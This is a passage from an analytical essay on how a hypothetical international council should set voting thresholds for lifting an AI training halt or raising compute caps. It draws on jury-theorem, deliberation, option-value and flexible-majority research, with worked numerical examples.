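When the two mistakes are equally bad, unanimity leads to both more often than simple majority does, and it allows a dangerous lifting four times as often. Adding members doesn't help. The chance of a dangerous lifting under unanimity would be 19% with six members, and it approaches 23% as the council grows. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* calls this the Jury Paradox. When a jury must be unanimous to convict, the chance of convicting an innocent defendant stays above a fixed floor however large the jury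 is.

The paradox mostly disappears when a premature lifting is treated as much worse than a needless delay, which is more likely to be the case for a halt. If it is treated as 100 times worse (R = 100), unanimity lets through fewer dangerous proposals than a threshold of eleven. It still approves about one in 9,000 of them, compared with about one in 70 million if all fifteen members voted honestly. The larger problem is that only 4% of safe proposals pass, so the average loss is 0.49 units per vote, barely better than never lifting the halt. For a council that fears premature resumption much more than delay, the main risk in the model is therefore that the halt stays in place after it is safe to lift.

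Pivotal reasoning also changes how members vote when the threshold is too low. If R is 100 and the council needs only eight votes, a member with a favourable reading knows that its vote matters only when the others have split seven to seven. One more favourable reading is too little evidence to justify lifting the halt, so in equilibrium members with favourable readings vote to lift only 56% of the time. If they always voted to lift on a favourable reading, a dangerous lifting would pass 5% of the time and a safe one 95%. In equilibrium, those figures fall to 0.13% and 19%. Members thus partly correct for the low threshold. At eleven votes they have nothing to correct, because the threshold already requires as much evidence as they would want.

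### Talking before the vote

Real jurors talk to each other before voting, and if they can't agree, a court can retry the case with a new jury. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000) added these two features to the model. He found that with either one, honest voting is an equilibrium under fairly general conditions, and unanimity then leads to fewer errors than any other rule.

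The argument from mistrials applies only partly to a halt. When a jury must be unanimous to acquit as well as to convict, each juror has a reason to vote honestly, because a false vote to convict could prevent a correct acquittal. A council doesn't have to be unanimous to keep the halt, so a lone false vote to lift it can't prevent a correct decision to keep it. The prospect of another vote helps in a different way, by raising R. As the table shows, members who see danger are much less tempted to vote for lifting when R is high.

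Discussion before the vote helps more. In Coughlan's model, jurors first hold a non-binding straw poll and see the totals. If they all want the same thing, they have no reason to misreport, and everyone can vote on the combined evidence. With R = 100, all fifteen members would vote to lift the halt whenever at least eleven reports indicated safety, so unanimity would perform exactly as well as a threshold of eleven.

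Gerardi and Yariv (2006), in *Deliberative Voting*, took this further by allowing any kind of discussion and letting members have different preferences. They proved that all thresholds except one vote and unanimity allow the same set of equilibrium outcomes. In the proof, members settle on a decision through discussion and then all vote for it. If the council needs anywhere from two to fourteen votes out of fifteen, no single member can change that result by defecting. The threshold also doesn't change a member's reasons for being honest in the discussion, because those depend on how its information affects the decision.

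Under unanimity, a member that dislikes the agreed decision to lift the halt can still block it. Unanimity therefore rules out some outcomes that the other thresholds allow and adds none. Whether this is a defect depends on which outcomes it rules out, since a government might use its veto to block a decision that would harm it.

The theorem concerns which outcomes are possible under each rule, so a council could still reach different outcomes under different rules. It also allows members to vote for something they oppose because the others are certain to pass it. Gerardi and Yariv show that without such votes, the rules remain equivalent if every member could be swayed by what the others know, but not if members are committed partisans. Suppose nine of twelve governments want to lift the halt and three want to keep it, whatever the evidence. If each votes for what it wants, the halt is lifted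 at any threshold up to nine votes and stays in place at ten or more, however long they talk.

### Why a veto can discourage candour

Members who disagree about how much evidence is enough may also mislead one another. *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2005) gives an example of a committee with three members, each holding one private piece of evidence. Cautious members want to lift the halt only if all three pieces indicate safety, while keen members want to lift it if at least one does. No member knows which kind the others are.

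Under unanimity, a keen member whose evidence indicates danger can falsely report safety without risk. The lie changes the outcome only if both other members have reported safety and at least one of them is cautious. In that case the keen member wants to lift the halt, so the lie gets it what it wants. If the others have evidence of danger, it can still vote no.

Under majority rule, the same lie can backfire. It may persuade two cautious members who have seen safety, which is what the liar hopes for. But it may also persuade two keen members who have seen danger, and they could then lift the halt when all three pieces of evidence were bad. The keen member would not want that and could not stop it. If c is the chance that any other member is cautious, honesty is best for the keen member when:

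((1 − c)/c)² ≥ p(1 − p) / ((1 − p)³ + p³)

With p = 0.7, keen members report honestly if c is at most about 57% and, by symmetry, cautious members do so if c is at least about 43%. With p = 0.9, the range in which both are honest widens to between 26% and 74%. Good evidence makes honesty easier because members who have seen the same evidence are more likely to want the same outcome.

Austen-Smith and Feddersen then prove more generally that complete honesty under unanimity is possible only if everybody knows that all members would agree whenever they had the same evidence. Every other threshold can support complete honesty whenever unanimity can, but the reverse is not true.

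Majority rule loses this advantage when members know one another's preferences. Coughlan showed that if preferences are known and different, no voting rule can guarantee an honest straw poll. Austen-Smith and Feddersen conclude that requiring people to declare their biases before a debate discourages them from sharing what they know. For a halt council, knowing which governments profit from lifting the halt would make their votes easier to interpret, but it may make the discussion before the vote less honest. Since the main commercial interests would be obvious anyway, the council might get little of the benefit that majority rule has in the model.

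### What people do in experiments

In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey had groups of three or six people vote on which of two jars an experimenter had chosen. One jar stood for guilt. Each subject saw the colour of one ball, which indicated the right jar 70% of the time. The groups decided by majority rule or unanimity, with or without a straw poll first.

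Without a straw poll, many subjects voted strategically under unanimity. In groups of three, those whose ball indicated innocence voted to convict 36% of the time, close to the predicted 31%. In groups of six, they did so 48% of the time, below the predicted 65%. Subjects in the larger groups whose ball indicated guilt voted to acquit about a tenth of the time, though the theory predicts they never would. At those rates, a group of six would convict an innocent defendant about 5% of the time, rather than the predicted 19%, and acquit a guilty one almost 80% of the time, rather than the predicted 48%.

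Individuals behaved roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer expected, but groups convicted the innocent less often under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of the prediction. Stray votes for acquittal matter more under unanimity, since one is enough to block a conviction. A halt council that required unanimity would face the same effect. If each of fifteen governments had a 5% chance of voting no for some unrelated reason, such as a domestic quarrel, a proposal that all of them considered safe would still fail more than half the time.

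The straw polls made subjects more honest. Gerardi and Yariv note that subjects tended to reveal what they had seen, but less fully than Coughlan's theory predicted. They also describe an experiment by Alan Blinder and John Morgan in which groups discussed a statistical puzzle and a problem in monetary policy. Groups that had to be unanimous did not take significantly longer to decide than groups using majority rule. This is weak evidence against the steep decision costs Buchanan and Tullock expected near unanimity, although Blinder and Morgan's subjects had nothing to gain by holding out.

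Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv tested the effect of free discussion in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (2011). Groups of nine, some with shared interests and others with conflicting ones, made decisions by simple majority, two-thirds or unanimity. Without discussion, the rules produced clearly different results, broadly as the theory predicted. When subjects could message one another, most of the difference disappeared and decisions improved under every rule. Some errors were unavoidable, because when nine pieces of evidence are each right 70% of the time, most of them will be wrong in about 10% of cases.

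The main surprise was that subjects consistently revealed their evidence in public messages, even though those with conflicting interests often had reason to conceal it. That is encouraging for a halt council, but the subjects were playing for modest sums and did not answer to a parliament or an AI industry. In a later experiment that made messages costly, people communicated less and the differences between the voting rules returned.

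### Separating a no from a veto

Under unanimity, a member can't vote no to signal that it has seen evidence of danger without also blocking the proposal. In *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* (2018), Laurent Bouton, Aniol Llorente-Saguer and Frédéric Malherbe propose letting each member vote yes, vote no or veto. A proposal passes if it gets enough yes votes and nobody vetoes it. They find that no member is worse off on average under such a rule than under ordinary unanimity, and some are better off.

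Suppose the council of fifteen needs eleven yes votes and no vetoes, with R = 100 and p = 0.7. A member that sees danger can vote no without blocking the proposal. If it shares the others' goals, it also has no reason to veto, because its veto matters only when at least eleven others have voted yes. In that case, the odds that lifting is safe are at least 377 to 1, even counting the member's own evidence against it. A safe proposal would therefore pass 52% of the time, the same as under a plain threshold of eleven, compared with 4% under unanimity. A government that would suffer from lifting regardless of the evidence could still protect itself with a veto.

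The gain depends on members using the veto only for that purpose. A rival that wants to prolong the halt can veto as easily as it could vote no under unanimity, so the rule doesn't help against a government that would never agree to lift the halt. The rule is an improvement for a council that has already decided to give every member a veto, but it isn't a reason to grant those vetoes. Much of the gain also disappears if members can talk honestly before voting, because they no longer need to convey evidence through their votes.

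### Votes cast in public

Unlike all these groups, the members of a halt council would negotiate for months, vote under instructions from their capitals and usually know the result in advance. A government whose vote was the last one needed would know it was pivotal, instead of having to imagine it, because the other fourteen would have announced their positions. Voting in turn doesn't remove the problem either. According to *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, Eddie Dekel and Michele Piccione showed that sequential voting can have the same equilibrium that Feddersen and Pesendorfer found, and a run of votes that contradicts a juror's own evidence may make them more aware of being pivotal.

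Whether the last government should give way depends on where the others got their evidence. If all fourteen relied on the same tests, one separate and equally reliable evaluation that indicated danger would cancel out their agreement. A government with such an evaluation should hold out, even though the simplest form of the pivotal argument implies that it should join the majority.

A government might find it hard to hold out for reasons the models omit. In *Pivotal voting*, Davenport and Winet (2022) studied groups that can fail to reach a decision. They found that people whose votes could cause their group to punish someone were more likely to vote for punishment, and that observers considered a person who blocked the punishment more responsible for the outcome than one who went along with the others. Records of jury votes in Louisiana showed a sharp jump at the number needed to convict.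 A government that alone kept the halt in place would attract far more attention than a juror, and that attention could push it to give way. But a government whose voters feared AI might welcome the attention.

The results about candour probably carry over better than the exact voting probabilities. In most of these models, speakers can lie because nobody can check what they say. Governments could demand test records and send inspectors, which would make false reports riskier, but they would find it harder to detect a report that another government had withheld. Under unanimity, a government that wanted to resume training could withhold a worrying result, wait to see what the others had found, and still vote no if their evidence was also worrying.

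## Irreversible decisions and the value of waiting

A council that refuses to lift a halt this year can lift it next year, when its members may know more. If it lifts the halt and training proves dangerous, a later vote may not undo the harm. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studies a similar choice, whether to develop a wilderness that nobody could restore afterwards. It shows that the prospect of learning more is a reason to postpone, even for someone who is not averse to risk.

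Quasi-option value is the extra value of postponing an irreversible choice that comes from what people will learn while they wait. A cost-benefit analysis manual from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, credits the idea to 1974 work by Arrow and Fisher and by Henry. The concept applies only where people face uncertainty, cannot reverse the decision and have a chance to learn.

### A worked example

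Suppose a single decision-maker controls the halt. Resuming training is worth +10 if it is safe and −100 if it isn't. It has a 95% chance of being safe, and waiting one period shrinks both payoffs by a tenth.

| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Resume now | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 | 4.5 |
| Wait one period and learn the truth | 0.95 × 9 | 8.55 |
| Wait one period and learn nothing | 0.95 × 9 − 0.05 × 90 | 4.05 |

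The quasi-option value is 8.55 − 4.05, or 4.5. This is the expected loss that the information prevents, a 5% chance of losing 90. (It equals the value of resuming now only by coincidence.) Delay by itself loses 0.45, so someone who expects to learn the truth gains 4.05 by waiting. The literature on business investment defines option value as the gain from waiting rather than acting at once, which would be 4.05 here. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, discusses how the two values are related.

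Waiting can be worthwhile even if the information may not come. Waiting is better than resuming now if the chance of learning the truth in the next period is above one in ten. If the truth is certain to emerge on a known date, waiting is worthwhile for up to seven periods.

In this example, a premature resumption loses 100 and a needless period of halt loses 1, so the ratio of losses is 100 to 1. If the truth will be known next period, the odds that lifting is safe must be at least 100 to 1 to justify lifting now. If nobody will ever learn more, the choice is between lifting now and never lifting, and odds of 10 to 1 are enough. The example's 95%, which is odds of 19 to 1, justifies lifting now in the second case but not in the first.

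The threshold formula in the section on voter competence therefore already includes the value of waiting, because a mistaken refusal enters R as the loss of a single period. Requiring more votes because lifting is irreversible would count that value twice. On a council of fifteen with p = 0.7 and an even prior, lowering R from 100 to 10 lowers the threshold from eleven votes to nine, so the prospect of knowing the truth by next year accounts for two of the eleven votes.

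A council may learn that lifting the halt is safe and still fail to lift it. If a justified proposal has only a one-in-five chance of passing at each vote, waiting is worth 6.1 instead of 8.55. If the chance is one in ten, waiting is worth no more than resuming immediately. The value of waiting therefore depends on the voting rule, and members who know this may change how they vote today.

### When members don't know whether they will gain

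*The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules* (Messner and Polborn, 2012) models a group that can adopt an irreversible project now or vote on it again a year later. Members differ in what they stand to gain, rather than in their evidence about a shared danger. Each knows whether the project would benefit them this year, but not whether it would next year. If the group adopts it now, the gains and losses occur in both years.

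If members are equally likely to gain or lose, and the project could be anything from very good to very bad, simple majority is the best rule on average when the first vote is final. With the option to wait, the best threshold rises to between 7/11 (about 64%) and two-thirds, give or take a vote for rounding. For a council of fifteen, it is exactly ten votes. Every stricter rule, including unanimity, then does better on average than simple majority.

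A supermajority requirement blocks more proposals, but it also changes how members vote and sometimes makes them less cautious. The table shows the results of the model's formulas for two proposals before a council of fifteen.

| Proposal, with yearly gains and losses | Whose vote | Expected from adopting now | Expected from waiting, 8 votes needed | Expected from waiting, 10 votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
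| Winners gain 80, losers lose 20 | A member who loses this year | 10 | 20 | 8 |
| Winners gain 22, losers lose 78 | A member who gains this year | −6 | −9 | −1 |

The first proposal does far more good than harm. Under simple majority rule, members who would lose this year vote against it, because it has a good chance of passing next year, when they may be among the winners. As a result, it passes at the first vote only half the time. If the council needs ten votes, those members can't count on a second chance, so they vote for the proposal and it passes unanimously.

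The second proposal does more harm than good, and even this year's winners expect to lose from it over the two years. Under simple majority they still vote for it to get this year's gain, because it would probably come back next year and might pass when they were among the losers. A threshold of ten makes it unlikely to pass against them next year, so everyone votes no.

These reactions also explain Messner and Polborn's surprising result that a group can be better off if it cannot postpone a decision. An individual never loses by having an extra option, since they can ignore it, but members of a group have to worry about how others will use it. If the first vote were final, the good proposal in the table would pass unanimously and the bad one would fail unanimously, even under simple majority. Messner and Polborn prove that with more than five members, the average payoff is higher without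 the option to wait, even when the group uses the best threshold for each case.

They find that using different thresholds for the two votes removes this disadvantage. The first should be close to simple majority and the second at least 7/11. But they doubt that a group could usually tell a new proposal from a modified old one. A halt council would have this problem, since the sponsors of a failed proposal could change its compute cap slightly and call the proposal new. A stricter second vote would also make lock-in more likely if the first vote had failed by mistake.

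A supermajority can be best even when a decision might be reversible. Messner and Polborn also consider projects that the group may be able to end after a year, by a vote with the same threshold. If the chance of being able to end the project is at most one half, the best threshold in groups of at least 31 members is still between 7/11 and three-quarters. A supermajority makes any decision likely to last, so members have to think about both years when they vote.

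The figure of ten votes out of fifteen in Messner and Polborn's paper rests on assumptions that fit a halt badly. Their model includes no catastrophe and no learning about safety, and it requires members to be unsure of their own future interests. They find that the best rule moves towards simple majority as those interests become more predictable, and a government whose companies lead the field would probably have a fair idea of whether it would gain from lifting the halt.

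### How a low threshold can fail

*Brexit* (Moldovanu and Rosar, 2021) models voting that can go on indefinitely. It was motivated by the United Kingdom's 2016 referendum, in which a simple majority was enough to leave the European Union. In the model, leaving is permanent, like a premature resumption, while a vote to remain allows another vote later. In each period, leaving is worth 1 to some voters and 0 to the rest, and remaining is worth one half to everybody. The share of voters who would gain from leaving changes unpredictably between periods.

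Remaining keeps the choice open, so leaving is best only when clearly more than half of the voters would gain. Suppose the share who would gain is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Under the paper's formulas, the best threshold is 59% if each period counts half as much as the one before, 69% if it counts 80% as much, and 76% if it counts 90% as much. Simple majority does worse because voters respond to this period's gains and ignore the value of being able to decide later.

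A low threshold can fail badly when it is best never to leave. If voters expect the group to remain, all of them vote to remain, including those who would gain from leaving this period. But if they expect a majority to leave soon regardless of how they vote, those who would gain from leaving this period have little reason to wait, so they vote to leave and make the expectation come true. In a halt, governments with leading developers might think the halt is about to end anyway and vote to resume a race they would all prefer to avoid.

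A high enough threshold prevents this because voters can no longer expect the group to leave soon. Two-thirds may be too low. In one of Moldovanu and Rosar's examples, about 43% of voters would gain from leaving in an average period. If each period counts 90% as much as the one before, their formulas require a threshold above about 78%, which is at least twelve votes on a council of fifteen.

Moldovanu and Rosar find that setting the threshold too low can be far more harmful than setting it too high. The loss from a threshold that is too low can grow without limit as voters care more about the future. When leaving is likely to be beneficial, the loss from a threshold that is too high stays below the difference between a good and a bad period for one voter. The loss is limited because voters who would lose from leaving now, but expect to gain later, start voting to leave rather than face a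 very long delay.

The limit on the loss is much less reassuring about lock-in than it sounds. It depends on opponents changing their votes, which they do because each expects to be a winner in most future periods. A government that profits from the halt every year would have no such reason. If there were enough of these governments to block a proposal, too high a threshold could prolong the halt indefinitely, and the limit would not apply.

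### Two votes, or a margin

Treaty negotiators wouldn't know the exact numbers needed to choose the best threshold, so Moldovanu and Rosar look for rules that work without them. In an earlier version of the paper, Moldovanu and Rosar (2019) analyse a rule under which leaving requires majorities in two consecutive periods. The economist Kenneth Rogoff had suggested a similar rule for Brexit, requiring two popular votes at least two years apart and then a 60% vote in the House of Commons.

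When it is best never to leave, requiring two votes stops the rush to do so at any threshold from a simple majority upwards. After a vote to remain, the next vote can only make leaving possible in the following period. Because that vote offers no immediate gain, voters consider only the long-term consequences, and if those are bad, they all vote to keep the option closed.

The drawback of this rule is that one vote to remain delays leaving by at least two periods. When leaving would sometimes be a good idea, no threshold can make the rule fully efficient. Higher thresholds make these delays more frequent, so requiring two simple majorities often works better than requiring two supermajorities.

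A second vote would also give a halt council a chance to catch an error. If fifteen members each judge independently and are right 70% of the time, with fresh evidence before each vote, two simple majorities in a row would approve a safe lifting 90% of the time and a dangerous one 0.25% of the time. A single vote requiring ten votes in favor does worse on both counts, at 72% and 0.4%, though it can lift the halt a period sooner. But if both votes rely on the same evidence, and that evidence is misleading 5% of the time, two simple majorities would approve a dangerous lifting nearly 5% of the time, so new tests between the votes matter more than the delay itself.

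Moldovanu and Rosar's other proposal requires the same winning margin to leave as to remain for good. If neither side reaches it, the group votes again in the next period. They took the idea from Nigel Farage, a leading Brexit campaigner, who warned before the referendum that a narrow win for Remain would not settle the matter but a two-to-one win would.

Voters who fear a bad decision in the future can now prevent it by voting in large numbers to remain. When never leaving is best and voters care enough about the future, this removes the rush to leave, whatever the margin. The proof applies to the earlier example only if each period counts at least 92% as much as the one before, whereas the two-vote rule also works at 90%. When leaving is sometimes best, the margin rule can achieve the ideal result without the delays of the two-vote rule, but only if the required majority is exactly right.

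Moldovanu and Rosar acknowledge that the margin rule is useful only if the group can commit to remaining. A halt council probably couldn't make that commitment, since governments can renegotiate a treaty, and it shouldn't want to. If one lopsided vote made the halt permanent, and the members had misread the evidence, the rule would lock in their mistake. A council could adopt a weaker version in which a clear defeat postponed the next vote by several years. That would discourage sponsors from bringing back the same proposal every year, but it would weaken the effect that makes the rule work in the model.

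### Learning by trying

All these models assume that people learn while they wait. Strulovici (2010), in *Learning While Voting*, studies the opposite case, in which people learn about an option only by trying it. A group chooses between a safe option and a risky one, which it can abandon at any time. While the risky option is in use, some members discover they benefit from it.

Strulovici finds that the group stops experimenting too early. A member who has the deciding vote today may lose it tomorrow as others learn what they want. If enough of them discover that they benefit from the risky option, they can keep it in place against everyone else's wishes, so members who haven't yet benefited vote to stop while they still can. In an earlier version, Strulovici (2008) showed that a group experiments less than any of its members would with sole control of all future decisions. Requiring unanimity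 can lead to either more or less experimentation than simple majority.

If a council allowed slightly larger training runs as a trial, a government without frontier developers might vote to end the trial even if it was going well. It would fear that the states profiting from it would soon have enough votes to make the increase permanent.

Freer, Martinelli and Wang (2019), in *Collective Experimentation*, tested the idea on 96 students in committees of three. A risky project paid each member either 500 tokens or 50, with equal probability, while a safe alternative paid everyone 350. If the committee tried the project, each member due 500 tokens had a 50% chance of finding out in the first round and, if they didn't, a 50% chance in the second. Half of the students voted by simple majority at every stage. The others could vote only at the start and the end, which in theory is better because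 the committee can't abandon a promising trial halfway.

Under the theory, if exactly one member had good news after the first round, the other two should have voted to stop, but committees stopped only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence against the theory than it looks, because the students had little to gain by following it. A member without good news could expect about 346 tokens from continuing and 350 from stopping, a difference of about 20 cents.

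More surprisingly, committees that skipped the middle vote did worse, although that rule was supposed to be better. They lost an average of 14 tokens compared with choosing the safe project, while committees that voted at every stage lost 3. Many students kept voting for the risky project without any sign that they would benefit. The middle vote gave committees a chance to abandon bad projects that they might otherwise have adopted at the end. Over the last five of the fifteen rounds, when students had learned to vote better, committees with the middle vote gained about 8 tokens and those without it lost about 1.

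This supports having a halt council vote partway through any trial, even though some governments may use the vote to stop a trial that is going well. However, the students could always fall back on the safe project, while a council could fall back on the halt only if the trial had not caused a catastrophe.

### Does waiting teach enough?

The case for waiting depends on what people can learn during the halt. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information about the effects of development would arrive over time whether or not anyone developed the land. This is only partly true for AI. Under a halt, researchers could keep studying existing models and improving safety tests, but they could not test the more capable systems from which Bostrom expects them to learn fastest.

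Waiting can be worthwhile even if progress is as slow as Lifland expects. In the worked example, it is still worthwhile if a decisive answer arrives within seven periods, but not if the tests never improve. A halt that began with plans for research could easily end up in the second situation if governments stopped funding the work.

A small trial resumption might reveal more than waiting. Suppose the decision-maker can keep waiting, with a one-in-five chance of learning the truth in each period. Waiting is then worth 6.1. A trial certain to reveal the truth within one period would be worth 8.55, minus the expected harm from the trial itself. With the original payoffs, the trial is better unless its chance of causing a catastrophe, if training is dangerous, is about half or more. If a catastrophe would lose 1,000 instead of 100, that chance must be below 5% for the trial to be better.

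A trial can also give false reassurance, since a somewhat larger model may behave well although a much larger one would not. Even if the trial itself is harmless, the decision-maker can tolerate this in about half of dangerous cases when a catastrophe would lose 100, but in only about 5% when it would lose 1,000. The case for learning by trying is therefore strongest when the worst outcome is bad but survivable, and it weakens quickly as the outcome approaches extinction. (Gradual increases in the cap are one way to run such trials.)

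### Is the halt itself reversible?

Quasi-option value favours whichever choice keeps more options open, which people usually assume is the halt. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too, for example when it requires equipment that has no other use. A halt would also cause irreversible harm, such as the deaths that better medicine would have prevented.

The halt might also become politically impossible to end. Suppose, as before, that waiting has a one-in-five chance of revealing the truth each period. Waiting is then better than resuming now only while the chance that the halt becomes permanent is below about 9% per period. A council could reduce this danger by lowering the threshold, but it would then be more likely to lift the halt before it knew enough.

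The example is far more sensitive to covert training. If resuming openly would completely remove the risk that a secret project causes the same catastrophe, waiting is worse than resuming now once that risk exceeds about 0.4% per period. Complete removal is doubtful, because open competition could also lead to reckless projects. If resuming removed only half of the risk, the figure would be roughly twice as high.

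## Thresholds that rise with the size of the compute increase

Raising the compute cap tenfold as a trial is less risky than ending the halt, so a council could reasonably require fewer votes for it. *Flexible Majority Rules in democracyville* (Gersbach, 2017) uses the term "flexible majority rules" for rules whose threshold depends on the proposal.

### How flexible majority rules work

Economists designed these rules for public projects. Under simple majority rule, 51 people out of 100 can approve a road that benefits them, make everybody pay for it and leave the group worse off. Erlenmaier and Gersbach, in *Flexible Majority Rules*, let the required majority vary with the proposal and added three restrictions: only people on the winning side pay for the project, nobody receives a subsidy, and making proposals is costly. They found that in many cases this combination is the best possible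 for society.

*Semi-flexible majority rules for public good provision* (Gersbach and Tejada, 2024) describes another version, in which a group chooses an amount, which is closer to setting a cap. The group starts at the lowest level and votes on one small increase after another. The first increase needs one vote, the second needs two, and so on up to unanimity. Voting stops at the first increase that fails. Suppose six of fifteen members want a high level and nine want a low one. The six support every increase and the nine oppose them all, so the sixth passes and the seventh fails. The designers choose the sixth level to be the best one for a group in which exactly six members want a high level, so voting stops at the best level for this group.

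Gersbach proved that thresholds that rise with the size of the increase lead to the best level of compute for any split between two types of member. Gersbach and Tejada show that no procedure always finds the best level when there are three or more types, because members with intermediate views can gain by misstating them.

One drawback is that a small minority can push through the first few increases. Gersbach fixes this by raising any lower threshold to a simple majority, but the group then no longer always reaches the best level. A halt council would surely need this change, since few states would sign a treaty that let one government raise the cap.

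In *Optimal Voting Rules* (2016), Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi allow for a wider range of preferences and look for the thresholds that do best on average. In a very large group whose members' preferences are independent, a single fixed threshold does almost as well as a varying one. If preferences are correlated, the threshold has to vary with the proposal, however large the group is. Governments' views on AI would probably be correlated, since the same incidents and test results would influence all of them.

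These results require the people who write the rules to know a lot about the stakes. *On the limits of democracy* (Gersbach, 2011) proves that no set of rules can guarantee the best outcome if the writers don't know how much a project's winners will gain and its losers will lose. Suppose 60 people vote for a project because they would each gain ten units, and 40 vote against it because they would lose. The vote is the same whether the 40 would lose five units each, in which case the project does more good than harm, or 20 each, in which case it does more harm than good. The drafters of a halt treaty would have the same problem, because they could only guess how much damage a given increase in the cap might do.

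### A schedule for the compute cap

If council members share a goal and differ only in how they read the evidence, the threshold formula from the section on voter competence still gives a higher threshold for a larger compute increase, as long as R rises with the size of the increase. Suppose R is 10 for a tenfold increase in compute and grows tenfold with each further tenfold increase. The table applies the formula to a council of fifteen with p = 0.7 and r = 0.5, starting from a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

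| New cap (FLOP) | R | Votes needed | Chance that a safe increase passes | Chance that a dangerous increase passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 10 | 9 | 87% | 1.5% |
| 10^26 | 100 | 11 | 52% | 0.07% |
| 10^27 | 1,000 | 12 | 30% | 0.009% |
| 10^28 | 10,000 | 13 | 13% | 0.0009% |

Because the formula uses the logarithm of R, a tenfold rise in R adds only about 1.4 votes before rounding. Even so, no single threshold suits every row. If the council required eleven votes for every increase, a safe tenfold increase would pass 52% of the time instead of 87%, and a dangerous ten-thousandfold increase would pass about 77 times as often as it would if thirteen votes were required.

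The link between compute and R is an assumption. Scher and colleagues say nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities. The next table shows the votes needed if R starts at 10 but grows at a different rate.

| Growth in R with each further tenfold rise in compute | Tenfold increase | Hundredfold | Thousandfold | Ten-thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
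| Threefold | 9 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Tenfold | 9 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Hundredfold | 9 | 12 | 15 | more than 15 |

R plausibly rises at first. Many existing models took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, so the first step would mostly return the world to a scale it had already survived. But a cap of 10^28 FLOP might allow systems unlike any that people had tested.

But R can't keep growing tenfold forever, because no outcome is worse than extinction. With annual votes, the highest value calculated earlier from Jones's model was about 1,700, which requires twelve votes. A larger increase may also bring larger benefits, so refusing it needlessly would lose more. If the benefits grew as fast as the danger, R would stay the same, and so would the threshold.

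The formula's other inputs probably also change with the size of the increase, in ways that raise the threshold. A thousandfold increase is less likely to be safe than a tenfold one. If r were 0.1 for the thousandfold increase, the threshold would be thirteen votes instead of twelve. Members would also find larger increases harder to judge, because the systems they allowed would be further from anything members had seen. If p fell to 0.6 for a hundredfold increase, the threshold would rise from eleven votes to fourteen. Poorer judgment may be a stronger reason for a rising threshold than a higher R.

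### Existing rules of this kind

The clearest examples come from local taxation in the United States. According to Gershkov and colleagues, Nebraska's legislature can raise property taxes in line with consumer prices by a simple majority. Increases beyond that, up to 5%, need three-quarters of the votes, and increases above 5% need a referendum. Gersbach mentions homeowner associations in Irvine, California, that require a larger majority for a larger rise in fees. In an earlier version of their paper, Gersbach and Tejada (2017) note that many constitutions, including Spain's, require larger majorities for larger changes.

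None of these cases closely resembles a halt council. A legislature that raises a tax too far can cut it the next year, and the size of the increase is a fairly good measure of what taxpayers lose. The *If Anyone Builds It* draft distinguishes a change to the cap from a "fundamental revision", which is a crude rising threshold. It would work better if the draft stated the number of FLOP at which a change becomes a fundamental revision.

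Florida's rule for funding county hospitals shows how a rising threshold can fail. Under the statute published by the Florida Senate, two-thirds of a county's governing body can approve a tax rate up to 10% above the "rolled-back rate", which is roughly the rate that would bring in the same revenue as the year before. A higher rate needs three-quarters or a referendum. Because the rolled-back rate is recalculated every year, a county that took the full 10% each time could more than double its revenue in eight years without needing a three-quarters vote, unless another limit applied.

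### Splitting a large increase

A halt council could likewise split a large increase in the compute cap into smaller ones. Raising the cap from 10^24 to 10^28 in one vote would need thirteen members in favor, but four tenfold increases would need only nine each. Suppose training is safe up to 10^27 and dangerous at 10^28. A proposal to go straight from 10^24 to 10^28 would pass about once in 115,000 votes. If the council had already reached 10^27 by smaller steps, the final increase to 10^28 would pass 1.5% of the time, about 1,700 times as often.

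The danger depends on how large a training run the cap allows, regardless of what the cap was before the latest vote. Gershkov and colleagues describe a procedure in which a group votes on successive increases and needs a larger majority the further it moves from the status quo. Under this procedure, splitting a large increase into smaller ones doesn't reduce the majority needed, unless a later council treats the raised cap as the new status quo.

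The most direct remedy is to measure every increase from the original cap. The step from 10^27 to 10^28 would then need thirteen votes regardless of how the council had reached 10^27. This closes the loophole, but it ignores what people learn between increases. If models at 10^27 had behaved well for years, the prior for the next step might be 0.99, and the formula would require eleven votes instead of thirteen.

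Cumulative counting also gives impatient governments a reason to prefer a big jump. Suppose all four steps are safe, the council votes once a year, and members make a new judgment each time. Getting to 10^28 in four steps would take about fourteen years on average, while a single proposal for 10^28 would take about eight to pass. The treaty would therefore also need to limit how far one vote can raise the cap.

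A milder version counts only recent increases. Gersbach and Pachl (2004), in *Flexible Majority Rules for Central Banks*, propose that the majority a central bank's council needs should depend on how much it changes the interest rate within a given period. With a five-year period, a halt council that had raised the cap tenfold would need eleven votes to do so again within five years, but only nine if it waited. A group of nine that waited five years between increases could still raise the cap to 10^28 fifteen years after the first increase.

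A minimum interval between increases, such as three years, would slow a series of small steps without making any of them harder to pass. As with two successive votes, the delay is useful only if new tests are run during it, and it postpones every safe increase, even when the evidence of safety is overwhelming. The interval should start only after a proposal passes, because if it started after every vote, a mistaken refusal would last three years instead of one.

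The council could also require a new safety finding before each vote, so that a single report could not justify several increases. Suppose one report wrongly indicates that training is safe up to 10^28, and each member reads it correctly 70% of the time. A single proposal for 10^28 would pass 13% of the time. If the council relied on the same report for four tenfold steps, all four would pass 57% of the time. New tests after each step would give evaluators a chance to notice the mistake.

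However, the evaluators could then block any increase by not finishing their work, which would give them some control over the agenda. Their findings would also rely partly on guesses about the next level of compute, though less for a tenfold increase than for a ten-thousandfold one.

Of these remedies, only cumulative counting ties the threshold to the level of danger. The treaty could make cumulative counting less rigid by letting new findings of a good safety record lower the threshold by a vote or two, but governments would then argue about what counts as a good record.

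### Compute or capability

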